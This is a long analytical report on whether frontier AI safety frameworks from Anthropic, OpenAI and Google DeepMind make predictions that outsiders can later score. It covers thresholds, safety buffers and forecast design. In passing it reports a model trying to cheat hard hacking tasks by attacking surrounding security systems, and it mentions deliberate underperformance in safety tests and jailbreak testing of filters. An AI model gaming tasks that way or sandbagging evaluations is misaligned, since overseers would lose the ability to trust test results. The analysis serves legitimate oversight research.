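# Checkable risk predictions in frontier AI safety frameworks, and auditing them later

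## Safety frameworks, safety cases and what makes a prediction checkable

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The frameworks cover severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and mostly leave everyday faults to other policies. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

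A developer that writes such a document must judge when its models will become dangerous enough to need stronger protections, and whether those protections will work. It is an open question in AI governance whether developers should publish these judgements as specific, dated predictions that outsiders can later compare with events.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections, known as mitigations, once a model reaches them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's mitigations for this threshold are classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous requests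 and answers), access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

Developers test a model to decide whether it needs the mitigations tied to a capability threshold. The developer starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the model to a catastrophe, and works out what the model would have to be able to do to make that catastrophe possible. It then runs evaluations for that ability, typically before release and sometimes during training. If the results come near the threshold, the mitigations must be in place before release. If they are not ready, many frameworks require the developer to hold back the release, and some require it to stop development too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found mitigations for released models in all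 twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also set out the original idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. METR asked developers to state what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. Part of the appeal was that people who expected catastrophe soon and people who thought the worry premature could accept the same rule without agreeing on a forecast, because a developer would stop only if tests found the dangerous ability. METR acknowledged that this relied on evaluations that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, and that the science of evaluation was very new.

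Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and, in its announcement, credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to name thresholds beyond which risk would be intolerable. The text of the commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, ends with this requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

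The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR's December 2025 list also has twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published a framework, and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the Seoul commitments.

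### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety framework applies to a whole company, while a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that one system is safe enough for use in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope, which describes the system, who can use it and how long the argument is valid; the objectives, which define "safe enough"; the evidence; and the arguments that link the evidence to the objectives. The developer must explain why following its framework keeps the risk acceptable, and therefore why the thresholds are set where they are, as well as show that it followed the framework.

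The worked sketch concerns a large model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The inability argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because tests show it falls short of a set of red lines. The case also relies on a forecast. It allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and better software around the model, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. If a year's expected improvement happens in four months, the old case expires early, and someone has to detect this.

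Nobody could check the headline number by waiting, which is a different problem. Suppose the true rate were a thousand times the limit, or one such event per ten thousand years of operation. A hundred such systems running for ten years would still have about a 90% chance of causing none.

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), whose authors think AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the practice. In the older industries, developers start the case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly use theirs to argue, at release, that tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed the tests at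 the end. A case written only at the end risks becoming "paper safety", an exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. It also gives nobody a reason to compare the developer's expectations with what has happened a year later. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that even traditional safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

A risk report is a periodic public document in which a developer states how large it thinks the risks from its models are, and why. Anthropic now promises one every three to six months. Each report must describe the threat models, test results and mitigations, estimate the risk that remains after mitigation, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review departures from the practices in the previous report, certain decisions to use models internally, and missed goals. This review does not have to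 compare the previous report's risk estimates with later events.

### Four kinds of statement

Developers mix several kinds of statement in these documents, sometimes within a few lines. For example, in its entry on the simpler chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining its protections, then says it expects to meet a further standard but cannot guarantee it. The four invented sentences below differ in what would count against them.

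A developer that says "We will test every new model for biological-weapons ability before we release it" has made a commitment, and one untested release would break it. The developer controls the outcome, so an auditor can check the commitment from records without having to predict anything. Such checks can be very exact. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed.

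If a developer writes "We aim to log all internal use of our models by the end of 2027" and its logs are incomplete on 1 January 2028, it has missed a goal but has not broken a promise or said anything false. The shortfall still counts against it, as would quietly lowering the target in the month before the deadline. In its current policy, Anthropic treats its plans for better security and safeguards as goals of this kind. It says the plans are not "hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly.

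An assessment such as "The risk that our current models contribute to a biological attack is low" is the hardest of the four to check against events. One would expect a year without an attack if the risk were low, and probably also if it were moderate. If an attack did happen, the developer could answer that "low" never meant zero. Critics do examine the reasoning behind such assessments, but later events seldom show who is right.

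A developer makes a prediction when it writes, "There is a 20% probability that, by 31 December 2027, an outside tester will get past our biology filter with a single reusable prompt." By that date, a tester will either have done this or not, and the developer cannot determine the outcome by keeping a promise.

The public learns less from a record of kept commitments than it seems, because a developer can install the promised filter on time, pass every audit of its conduct, and still be badly wrong about whether the filter works.

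### Falsifiability, and why probabilities escape it

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. *Falsifiability*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the simplest form of this logic. If a hypothesis H implies a checkable prediction O, and O turns out false, then H must be false too, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. If O turns out true, H is still not proved and may fail a later test. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation implies that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates at a certain rate. Astronomers measured a slightly different rate, which counts against the theory however many other tests it had passed.

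The claim "this filter stops every attempt" is falsifiable because one successful attempt would refute it. Nobody can refute "the risk is low" in the same way, at least until someone specifies what follows from it.

Probability forecasts fall in between. The forecast "there is a 20% probability that a tester will succeed" is compatible with both success and failure. A single outcome can strictly refute only forecasts of 0% or 100%, which careful forecasters rarely give. Popper acknowledged in 1934 that this difficulty looked at first like an almost insuperable objection to his own account of science. The usual response is to agree beforehand to treat a hypothesis as refuted if something happens that the hypothesis made very improbable.

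To apply that rule one needs many forecasts. Suppose a developer gives 10% to each of twenty separate events, and six of them happen. It should have expected two. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, the chance of six or more is

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.011,

or about one in ninety. No single event refuted anything, yet the set gives a strong reason to think that the developer underrates these risks.

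A prediction is checkable if an outsider can score it, so that over many cases the scores show whether the forecaster's probabilities deserve trust. This has to be a weaker standard than Popper's falsifiability. Forecasters call the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration, and they call a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known a scoring rule. Catastrophes are, one hopes, far too rare to supply the cases, so the scores would have to come mostly from lesser events, such as a tester getting past a filter. Treating the forecasts as independent is also a large assumption. One unusually capable new model might cross thresholds in biology, hacking and AI research within the same month, in which case twenty forecasts carry only as much information as perhaps four or five independent ones.

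### The parts of a checkable prediction

The hypothetical forecast about the biology filter is still too vague to score. Two honest people could disagree about what "get past" means, or about how to score the forecast if the developer replaces the filter halfway through. A complete version has six parts.

| Part | In the invented forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An outside tester gets past the biology filter with one reusable prompt |
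| Date | By 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 20% |
| Condition | The developer releases the model with this filter and does not replace it before that date |
| Resolution criterion | The prompt draws full answers to at least eight of ten questions fixed in advance, under a written marking guide |
| Judge | A named outside laboratory with no financial stake in the developer |

Stating the condition under which a prediction applies matters more in this field than in weather forecasting, because developers act on their own warnings. If a company predicts that its filter will fail and therefore replaces it, the original forecast should lapse and count neither for nor against the company. Without a stated condition, a company could claim any failed prediction of danger as successful prevention.

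Resolution criteria can be ambiguous even when they are written carefully. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one threshold partly by whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or a doubling in researchers' productivity, which need not double that pace. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of capabilities. If someone had made a probability forecast using the February wording, a person judging it later could have defended either reading.

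### The case for asking, and the case against

The main reason to ask developers for predictions is that their frameworks currently give outsiders little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against a standard for risk management. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score only 54%. The commitments were often so vague that a reader could not foresee what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had done it. More precise commitments would fix part of this problem, but they would not show whether the developer understands the risks. A record of predictions is more direct evidence of that. Developers have to make forecasts anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes preparing for capabilities that have not yet emerged as the special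 challenge of these frameworks, and a company that needs months to build a protection must already have some private view of when it will need it.

However, such predictions are hard to make. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough. Its first policy called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models. A year later, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Buhl and colleagues also warn against very specific advance commitments for future systems that nobody yet understands well. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company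 will not follow in practice. A duty to predict could similarly lead companies to produce numbers that no one inside them believes, or to choose easy questions to make their scores look good.

The difficulty is real, but it affects some of the six parts more than others. A developer that is unsure whether an event will happen can still give a valid forecast, such as 50%. Forecasting is harder when the developer cannot say what would count as the event. It can assign a probability to a filter failing a test if testers can attack the filter today with known methods and a fixed set of questions. Assigning a probability to crossing a threshold such as "dramatically accelerates AI research" is much harder unless the developer first defines how to measure it.

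## What the published frameworks predict now

The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in late 2026 contain many statements about the future, but an outsider could later judge very few of them right or wrong. Most of the dates are for goals the developer set for its own work, and most of the numbers are in definitions or describe tests it has already run. When a company says what it expects to happen in the world, it usually doesn't give a date or a number.

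Anthropic splits its framework between two documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version of 8 July 2026, contains the thresholds and procedures. The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), updated on 19 October, sets out the company's goals and what it expects as its models improve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version, from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. It overlaps with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April.

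All four kinds of statement occur in these documents.

| Developer | Statement | Kind | Date or number | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protections will be "at least as rigorous as those we have in place today" | Commitment | None | A weaker filter or control |
| OpenAI | At a Critical threshold, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Commitment | None | Development that continues without them |
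| Anthropic | Build a system that investigates attacks "with minimal or no human involvement" | Goal | 1 January 2027 | No such system by that date |
| Anthropic | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)" | Assessment | None | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with few resources are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" (to steal the model) | Assessment | None | Not specified |
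| Anthropic | Full automation of top research teams is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" | Prediction | Earliest date only | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI | It will update its framework before any of its models reaches a Critical threshold | Prediction | An order of events | A Critical model under the old version |
| Google DeepMind | Other groups will not put "significantly more effort" into AI research than Google does | Prediction | None | Not specified |

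### Dated goals

Anthropic gives more dates than the other two companies. By 1 January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI systems search them for threats. By 1 July 2027 it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It has also promised a policy proposal, due on 15 December 2026, on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

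One of these goals is for Anthropic to either publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain by then why it decided not to. This goal would be hard to fail, because Anthropic would miss it only by doing neither. Anthropic reports its own progress on all of these goals.

A goal can contain a prediction about the world, though, and Anthropic's notes on its past goals include one. In May 2026, while postponing a project on extreme security, the company wrote that it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years". In October it reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Whether the May prediction was wrong depends on what Anthropic had meant to isolate, the whole company or only the machines that run its models, and on how well the plan turns out. The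 May remark would have been a useful test of the company's foresight about its own security if it had included a definition and a probability.

### "As soon as early 2027"

A sentence in Anthropic's roadmap is the closest thing to a capability forecast in the three companies' frameworks. Anthropic considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could take over all the work of large teams of leading researchers, or at least dramatically speed it up. It is referring to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

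This is a striking prediction for a company to publish about its own product. Anthropic plans its security work around it, and a government that read it would learn that the company thinks there may be only months to prepare. But the prediction lacks most of the details needed to score it.

Anthropic's forecast gives no probability. Some readers will take "plausible" to mean 5% and others 50%, and they would need to prepare very differently for each. The forecast also gives only the earliest date for the automation, not a date by which Anthropic expects it, so Anthropic will not have been wrong if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2027, or by 2030. About the only outcome that would count against the forecast is automation that arrives too soon, say in December 2026.

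The predicted outcome is also loosely defined. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines when the company would consider AI research automated, but it has no matching definition for energy, robotics or weapons development, and Anthropic says its evaluations will focus on AI research for now. Anthropic, rather than an outside judge, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A scorable version, with an invented probability, might read: "There is a 25% probability that, by 30 June 2027, one of our models will meet our policy's threshold for automated AI research." Someone other than Anthropic would still need to decide whether the threshold had been met, because otherwise the company could determine the outcome of its own forecast by choosing when to announce that a model had met it.

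Anthropic adds that it expects to have accomplished most of the goals in its roadmap by the time such automation arrives. This conditional prediction is among the most useful kind because it concerns whether protections will be ready when they are needed. But "most" is vague, and Anthropic has since changed the goals. In October it retired its goal on alignment (keeping models' behaviour in line with its published principles), though it still lists systematic alignment audits among the things it expects to have done.

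The roadmap also shows how a forecast becomes hard to check when it has no date. Among the advances possible "in the next few months", Anthropic discusses models that could help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The passage just before it, on current capabilities, is dated 22 February 2026, but the goals higher up the page are from October. A reader in December cannot tell whether those few months ended in the summer or have only just begun.

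### Predictions about protections

Anthropic is more guarded about how well its protections will work. It "hopes and expects" that its current measures against biological and chemical misuse will stay robust to persistent attempts, and that most attackers will fail to steal its models. But it says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting and the risks keep changing.

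The caution is reasonable, because a company that guaranteed its filter would stop 99% of attacks next year would be promising something that depends on people it does not control. But a developer can make a forecast without guaranteeing anything. If it gives a 20% chance that its filter will fail within a year, a failure would not contradict the forecast. Attackers' ability to adapt is a reason to forecast a higher probability of failure or to cover a shorter period, and Anthropic could say which.

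OpenAI publishes more figures about protections, but they are results from past tests. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, reported that the company's forthcoming model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used known kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) to seek forbidden help with hacking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

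From this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This conclusion relies on an unstated prediction that new attackers with new methods will not do much better than the testers did. OpenAI could have stated that prediction, for example by forecasting the refusal rate on jailbreaks that outsiders discover in the three months after release, and then published the result.

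OpenAI already does much of the preparation for such a forecast internally. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to choose a way to measure each safeguard and set "an efficacy threshold" for it. These provide an outcome and the start of a resolution criterion, but there is still no date, probability or promise to publish.

### Forecasts that stay inside the company

OpenAI's framework also depends on forecasts of capability. The company may begin its safety review while a model is still in training "if justified by our forecasts". It requires extra safeguards for models that are "forecasted to reach" a Critical threshold, its higher level of danger, and it starts work on protections when a model looks likely to cross any threshold. The company says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, but its list of disclosures does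 not include the forecasts.

Google DeepMind builds a forecast into its testing schedule. It sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical capability levels and calls the gap between them a "safety buffer". A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the alert prompts a closer look and a response plan.

Suppose, for simplicity, that one test score captured the whole danger. Let C be the score at the critical level, A the score at the alert threshold, T the time until the next assessment and g the rate at which scores rise. A model that scores just below A today will stay below C until the next assessment only if

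A + gT < C, or equivalently g < (C − A)/T.

If the critical level were 80 points, the alert threshold 60 and the gap between assessments six months, Google DeepMind would be predicting that scores will rise by less than 20 points in six months. An auditor could later compare that prediction with the actual rise. Google DeepMind may also base an alert threshold on expert opinion and other information, which makes the implied prediction harder to extract, but the buffer between the threshold and the critical level still has to rest on some assumption about the speed of progress.

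Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress suggests that the buffer is too small. It may also move the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. Either change could be sensible, but each also corrects an earlier forecast. Readers could use a public log of the old and new thresholds to see how often the company had underestimated or overestimated progress.

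Other expectations in Google DeepMind's framework matter more than their place in the text suggests, because they justify lighter protection. The company recommends only moderate security against theft for models that greatly help hackers, partly because it thinks automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole one. For models that speed up AI research, it recommends less than the costliest security, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from combining models with company workflows, so a stolen model alone would be worth less. It also uses its own progress as evidence of how far a model can speed up AI research, because it does not expect other groups to put in significantly more effort.

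If any of these expectations is wrong, the protections that depend on it may be too weak. That makes these expectations good candidates for explicit forecasts, perhaps better than a general question about when a model will cross some dramatic threshold. The expectation about stolen models would need rewording so that testing it doesn't require a theft. A developer could instead predict how much an outside team would gain from the model without the company's internal tools, then have such a team test the prediction.

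Anthropic's October 2024 policy required "informal estimates" of how larger models and new research would affect capabilities and performance on the same tests. The current policy replaced that approach, and the forward-looking item in its list of required risk report contents is Anthropic's plans to monitor and reduce risks. The company may still make the estimates for its own use.

### A prediction that events overtook

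Events have since tested one prediction in OpenAI's framework. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at a Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

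On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework, so the update was still to come. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, quoting the definition from April 2025. It released the model two days later and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), called Astra its first model to reach that level.

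On a plain reading, the prediction failed. OpenAI could reply that it had updated its practice in substance, since in August it announced stricter isolation for risky computing work, wider monitoring and stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour. OpenAI gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether it was badly overconfident or made a fair guess that turned out to be wrong.

The same events show that even a commitment can be hard to judge. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the work that did. A strict reader might say that development never fully halted. OpenAI might answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that by the time it did, it had described the safeguards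 needed. The 2025 wording does not settle whether "cannot rule out" should trigger the halt.

One of OpenAI's looser predictions came true. In April 2025 the company wrote that its systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Ten months counts as soon by most standards, but three years might have too, so the company can claim little credit for its timing.

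### How far the criticism of vagueness still applies

Vague commitments were one reason company frameworks received low scores in 2025, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* noted the lack of quantitative thresholds. Both problems affect prediction, because a forecast about crossing a threshold can be no clearer than the threshold itself.

Two of the three leading companies have replaced the frameworks that were in force in 2025, so their scores might be different today, and not necessarily better. METR's December 2025 list includes Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, turning some firm commitments into public goals and adding the roadmap and the risk reports. In April, Google DeepMind added a set of lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI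 still uses the version on METR's list, so criticism of its wording still applies.

One such criticism identified a real weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI leaves the required level of assurance so open that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and notes that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August 2026, when a possibly Critical model was already in development.

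OpenAI does use some numbers, so the complaint that they are missing is only partly fair to it. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Critical threshold for AI that improves itself includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could probably check this. In biology, the High threshold is a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021, with no number for how much help is meaningful. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but a group of its own leaders then judges all the evidence and makes a recommendation to management.

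OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable before adding it to the categories it tracks most closely. It says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing those categories. Dangers that nobody can yet measure therefore go into a lower category for further research. That category includes deliberate underperformance in safety tests and a model's ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it, either of which could make forecasts in the tracked categories unreliable.

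The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argued in 2025 that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. This objection differs from the complaint about vagueness and is in some ways more serious. A company can admit uncertainty and still act in ways that make sense only if it is fairly confident. For example, Google DeepMind's safety buffer protects people only if capabilities do not jump too far between two assessments. A company that relies on it is betting that they will not, even if it also writes that the science is immature. Published probabilities would make such bets explicit but no safer, so a critic who thinks the whole approach is reckless might see little benefit in publishing them.

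### The developers' answer

All three companies reply that the science does not yet allow more detail. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. It also says that it cannot always anticipate which protections future models will need, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the relevant level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any major training run of a certain type continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

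Anthropic's record supports this answer. The company promised to define the tests for the next level of danger before its models reached the current one, but dropped the promise in March 2025, partly because capabilities did not arrive in neat levels. In February 2026 it reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised the definition of automated research in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that had published a forecast under the February wording would by now have had to withdraw it or restate it under the new wording twice.

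This is good evidence against tying long-range forecasts to thresholds that are still changing, but a weaker reason to publish no forecasts at all, because the companies already run some tests that stay the same from one model to the next. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters. The company ran the system against three generations of the filter, using the same eight questions it had set for outside testers. In all 24 combinations the system did at least as well as the best human attempt, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest had taken weeks to months. Anthropic could use these results to state a probability that the same system will break the next filter on the same questions within 48 hours. Three generations provide little data for a forecast, and real attackers will not limit themselves to eight questions,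 but the forecast could be checked within days of the new filter's completion.

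## Predicting when a capability threshold will be crossed

Developers define capability thresholds in phrases such as "significantly help", which nobody can score. To forecast when a model will cross a threshold, a developer must first replace the phrase with a test, and the design of that test affects the forecast.

### From words to a test

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included an unusually complete attempt at such a prediction. One of its thresholds was a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which means acquiring resources and keeping copies of itself running without human help. Anthropic planned to test for this with tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, and the policy listed five as placeholders. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would reach the threshold if it passed at least half of the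 tasks.

The number of tries allowed per task strongly affects whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at each task 10% of the time. In ten independent tries it passes a given task with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which gives it about a 77% chance of passing at least three tasks out of five. With one try per task, that chance would be below 1%. A forecast that this model would stay under the threshold would probably be wrong with ten tries and almost certainly right with one. Anthropic chose ten tries because it thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten.

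The developer also has to specify how much effort testers will put into drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can raise a model's score with better prompts, extra tools, more time per answer or further training. In 2023 Anthropic required the best techniques it knew of, but a year later it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ones, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A low score on those tests might have reflected the testers' effort more than the model's ability. A forecast that listed today's techniques would soon be out of date, so it is probably better to specify an amount of work, such as 200 staff-hours using the best methods known at the time of the test.

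A test's answer format can determine whether a forecast turns out to be right. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI used questions with one correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the test's makers later required models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A forecast of clear improvement would have been wrong on the first version and right on the second.

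A forecast date needs a condition, because a developer could make a forecast of "no crossing" come true by delaying its next model. Giving probabilities for several dates also helps. A government can plan better with a 10% probability by June 2027 and 35% by June 2028 than with either figure alone, and auditors have more to score afterwards.

Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure on a capability test even if the model has the ability. An outside judge would therefore need a version without that training, which a company may be reluctant to share.

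Finally, the developer has to decide what happens if the test saturates, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates dangerous models from merely capable ones. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model passed a test, the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious and write a new one. That may be sensible for safety decisions, but it would let a forecaster escape a wrong prediction. A fair rule would count the forecast as resolved once a model passes the original test, and the developer could then make a new forecast about a harder one. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a stricter rule for its own decisions, under which it would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

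A finished forecast might read as follows, with invented numbers: "If we train a new flagship model by 30 September 2027, there is a 30% probability that it will pass at least 20 of 40 secret tasks by 31 December 2027, with ten tries at each. Each task takes an expert two to eight hours. An outside laboratory will test a version without refusal training and may spend up to 200 staff-hours on prompts and tools. A pass counts even if we later decide the tasks were too easy."

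### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy also relied on a numerical forecast. Like Google DeepMind today, Anthropic left a safety buffer between the capability level at which its tests gave a warning and the level it was concerned about, but Anthropic specified the buffer's size.

The buffer used effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute also counts improvements in method. If a new technique gets the same performance from half the calculation, effective compute doubles for the same spending.

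Anthropic promised to repeat its warning tests every time effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model would need six times as much effective compute to gain the dangerous ability. If a model with effective compute E did not reach the warning threshold, Anthropic was in effect predicting that no model below 6E would have the dangerous ability. The next test would come at 4E at the latest, so effective compute could grow by a further factor of 6/4 = 1.5 while the evaluators worked.

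The company had also planned what to do if the forecast was wrong. If the real gap turned out to be larger than 6×, the company would write less cautious tests. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down access to the model, hold a detailed post-mortem and revise the policy. Before each training run, it would also produce internal forecasts for executives and the board, covering the model's abilities and how likely the model was to reach the next danger level.

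The buffer lasted thirteen months, until October 2024, when Anthropic conceded that it could not predict such a gap with confidence. It also reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a gap, and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

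The number was hard to defend because, to measure the gap, a developer needs to know what a model with six times the effective compute can do before anyone has built it. The developer can practise on existing models by checking whether tests on a smaller one would have predicted what a larger one could do. But this works only for abilities that some model already has, and the threshold concerns an ability that no model has yet shown.

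Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme in May 2024. It aimed to test its models every 6× in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It would design warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6× of a critical level. Because the testing interval and the margin were both 6×, the scheme left no room for a late test. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the testing interval was an "aim" and not a commitment.

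| Framework | When the developer tests | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every three months | 6× |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aims for every 6× and every three months of fine-tuning | 6×, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After 4× or six months of other improvements | No number; informal forecasts |
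| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new model's first external release, and after changes that could undermine the safety reasoning | A "safety buffer" with no number |

Google DeepMind has used a movable "alert threshold" since at least version 2.0 of its framework. In 2024, it also said it intended to forecast when models would reach critical levels. Its announcement of the first framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) mentioned research on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. A reliable measure of this kind would provide much of what is needed for a numerical buffer.

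In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates, which were in one respect a better basis for prediction. The company had to estimate how a model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of tests began, so each estimate came with a date and a test for checking it. A developer that published each round's estimates beside the next round's results would have a small record of scored predictions within two years. Anthropic said it wanted to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

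Neither company put a probability on the buffer. A safety margin has to hold nearly every time, so Anthropic was right not to rely on a number it did not trust. But it could have forecast, for example, an 80% chance that no model within 6× of the current one would pass a named test. That probability would be too low to justify continuing to train without other precautions, but outsiders could still have learned something from the forecast about how well the company understood its own models.

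### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic has found the threshold for AI that automates AI research the hardest to define. In 2024, a model met the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or if it dramatically sped up AI development. Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations.

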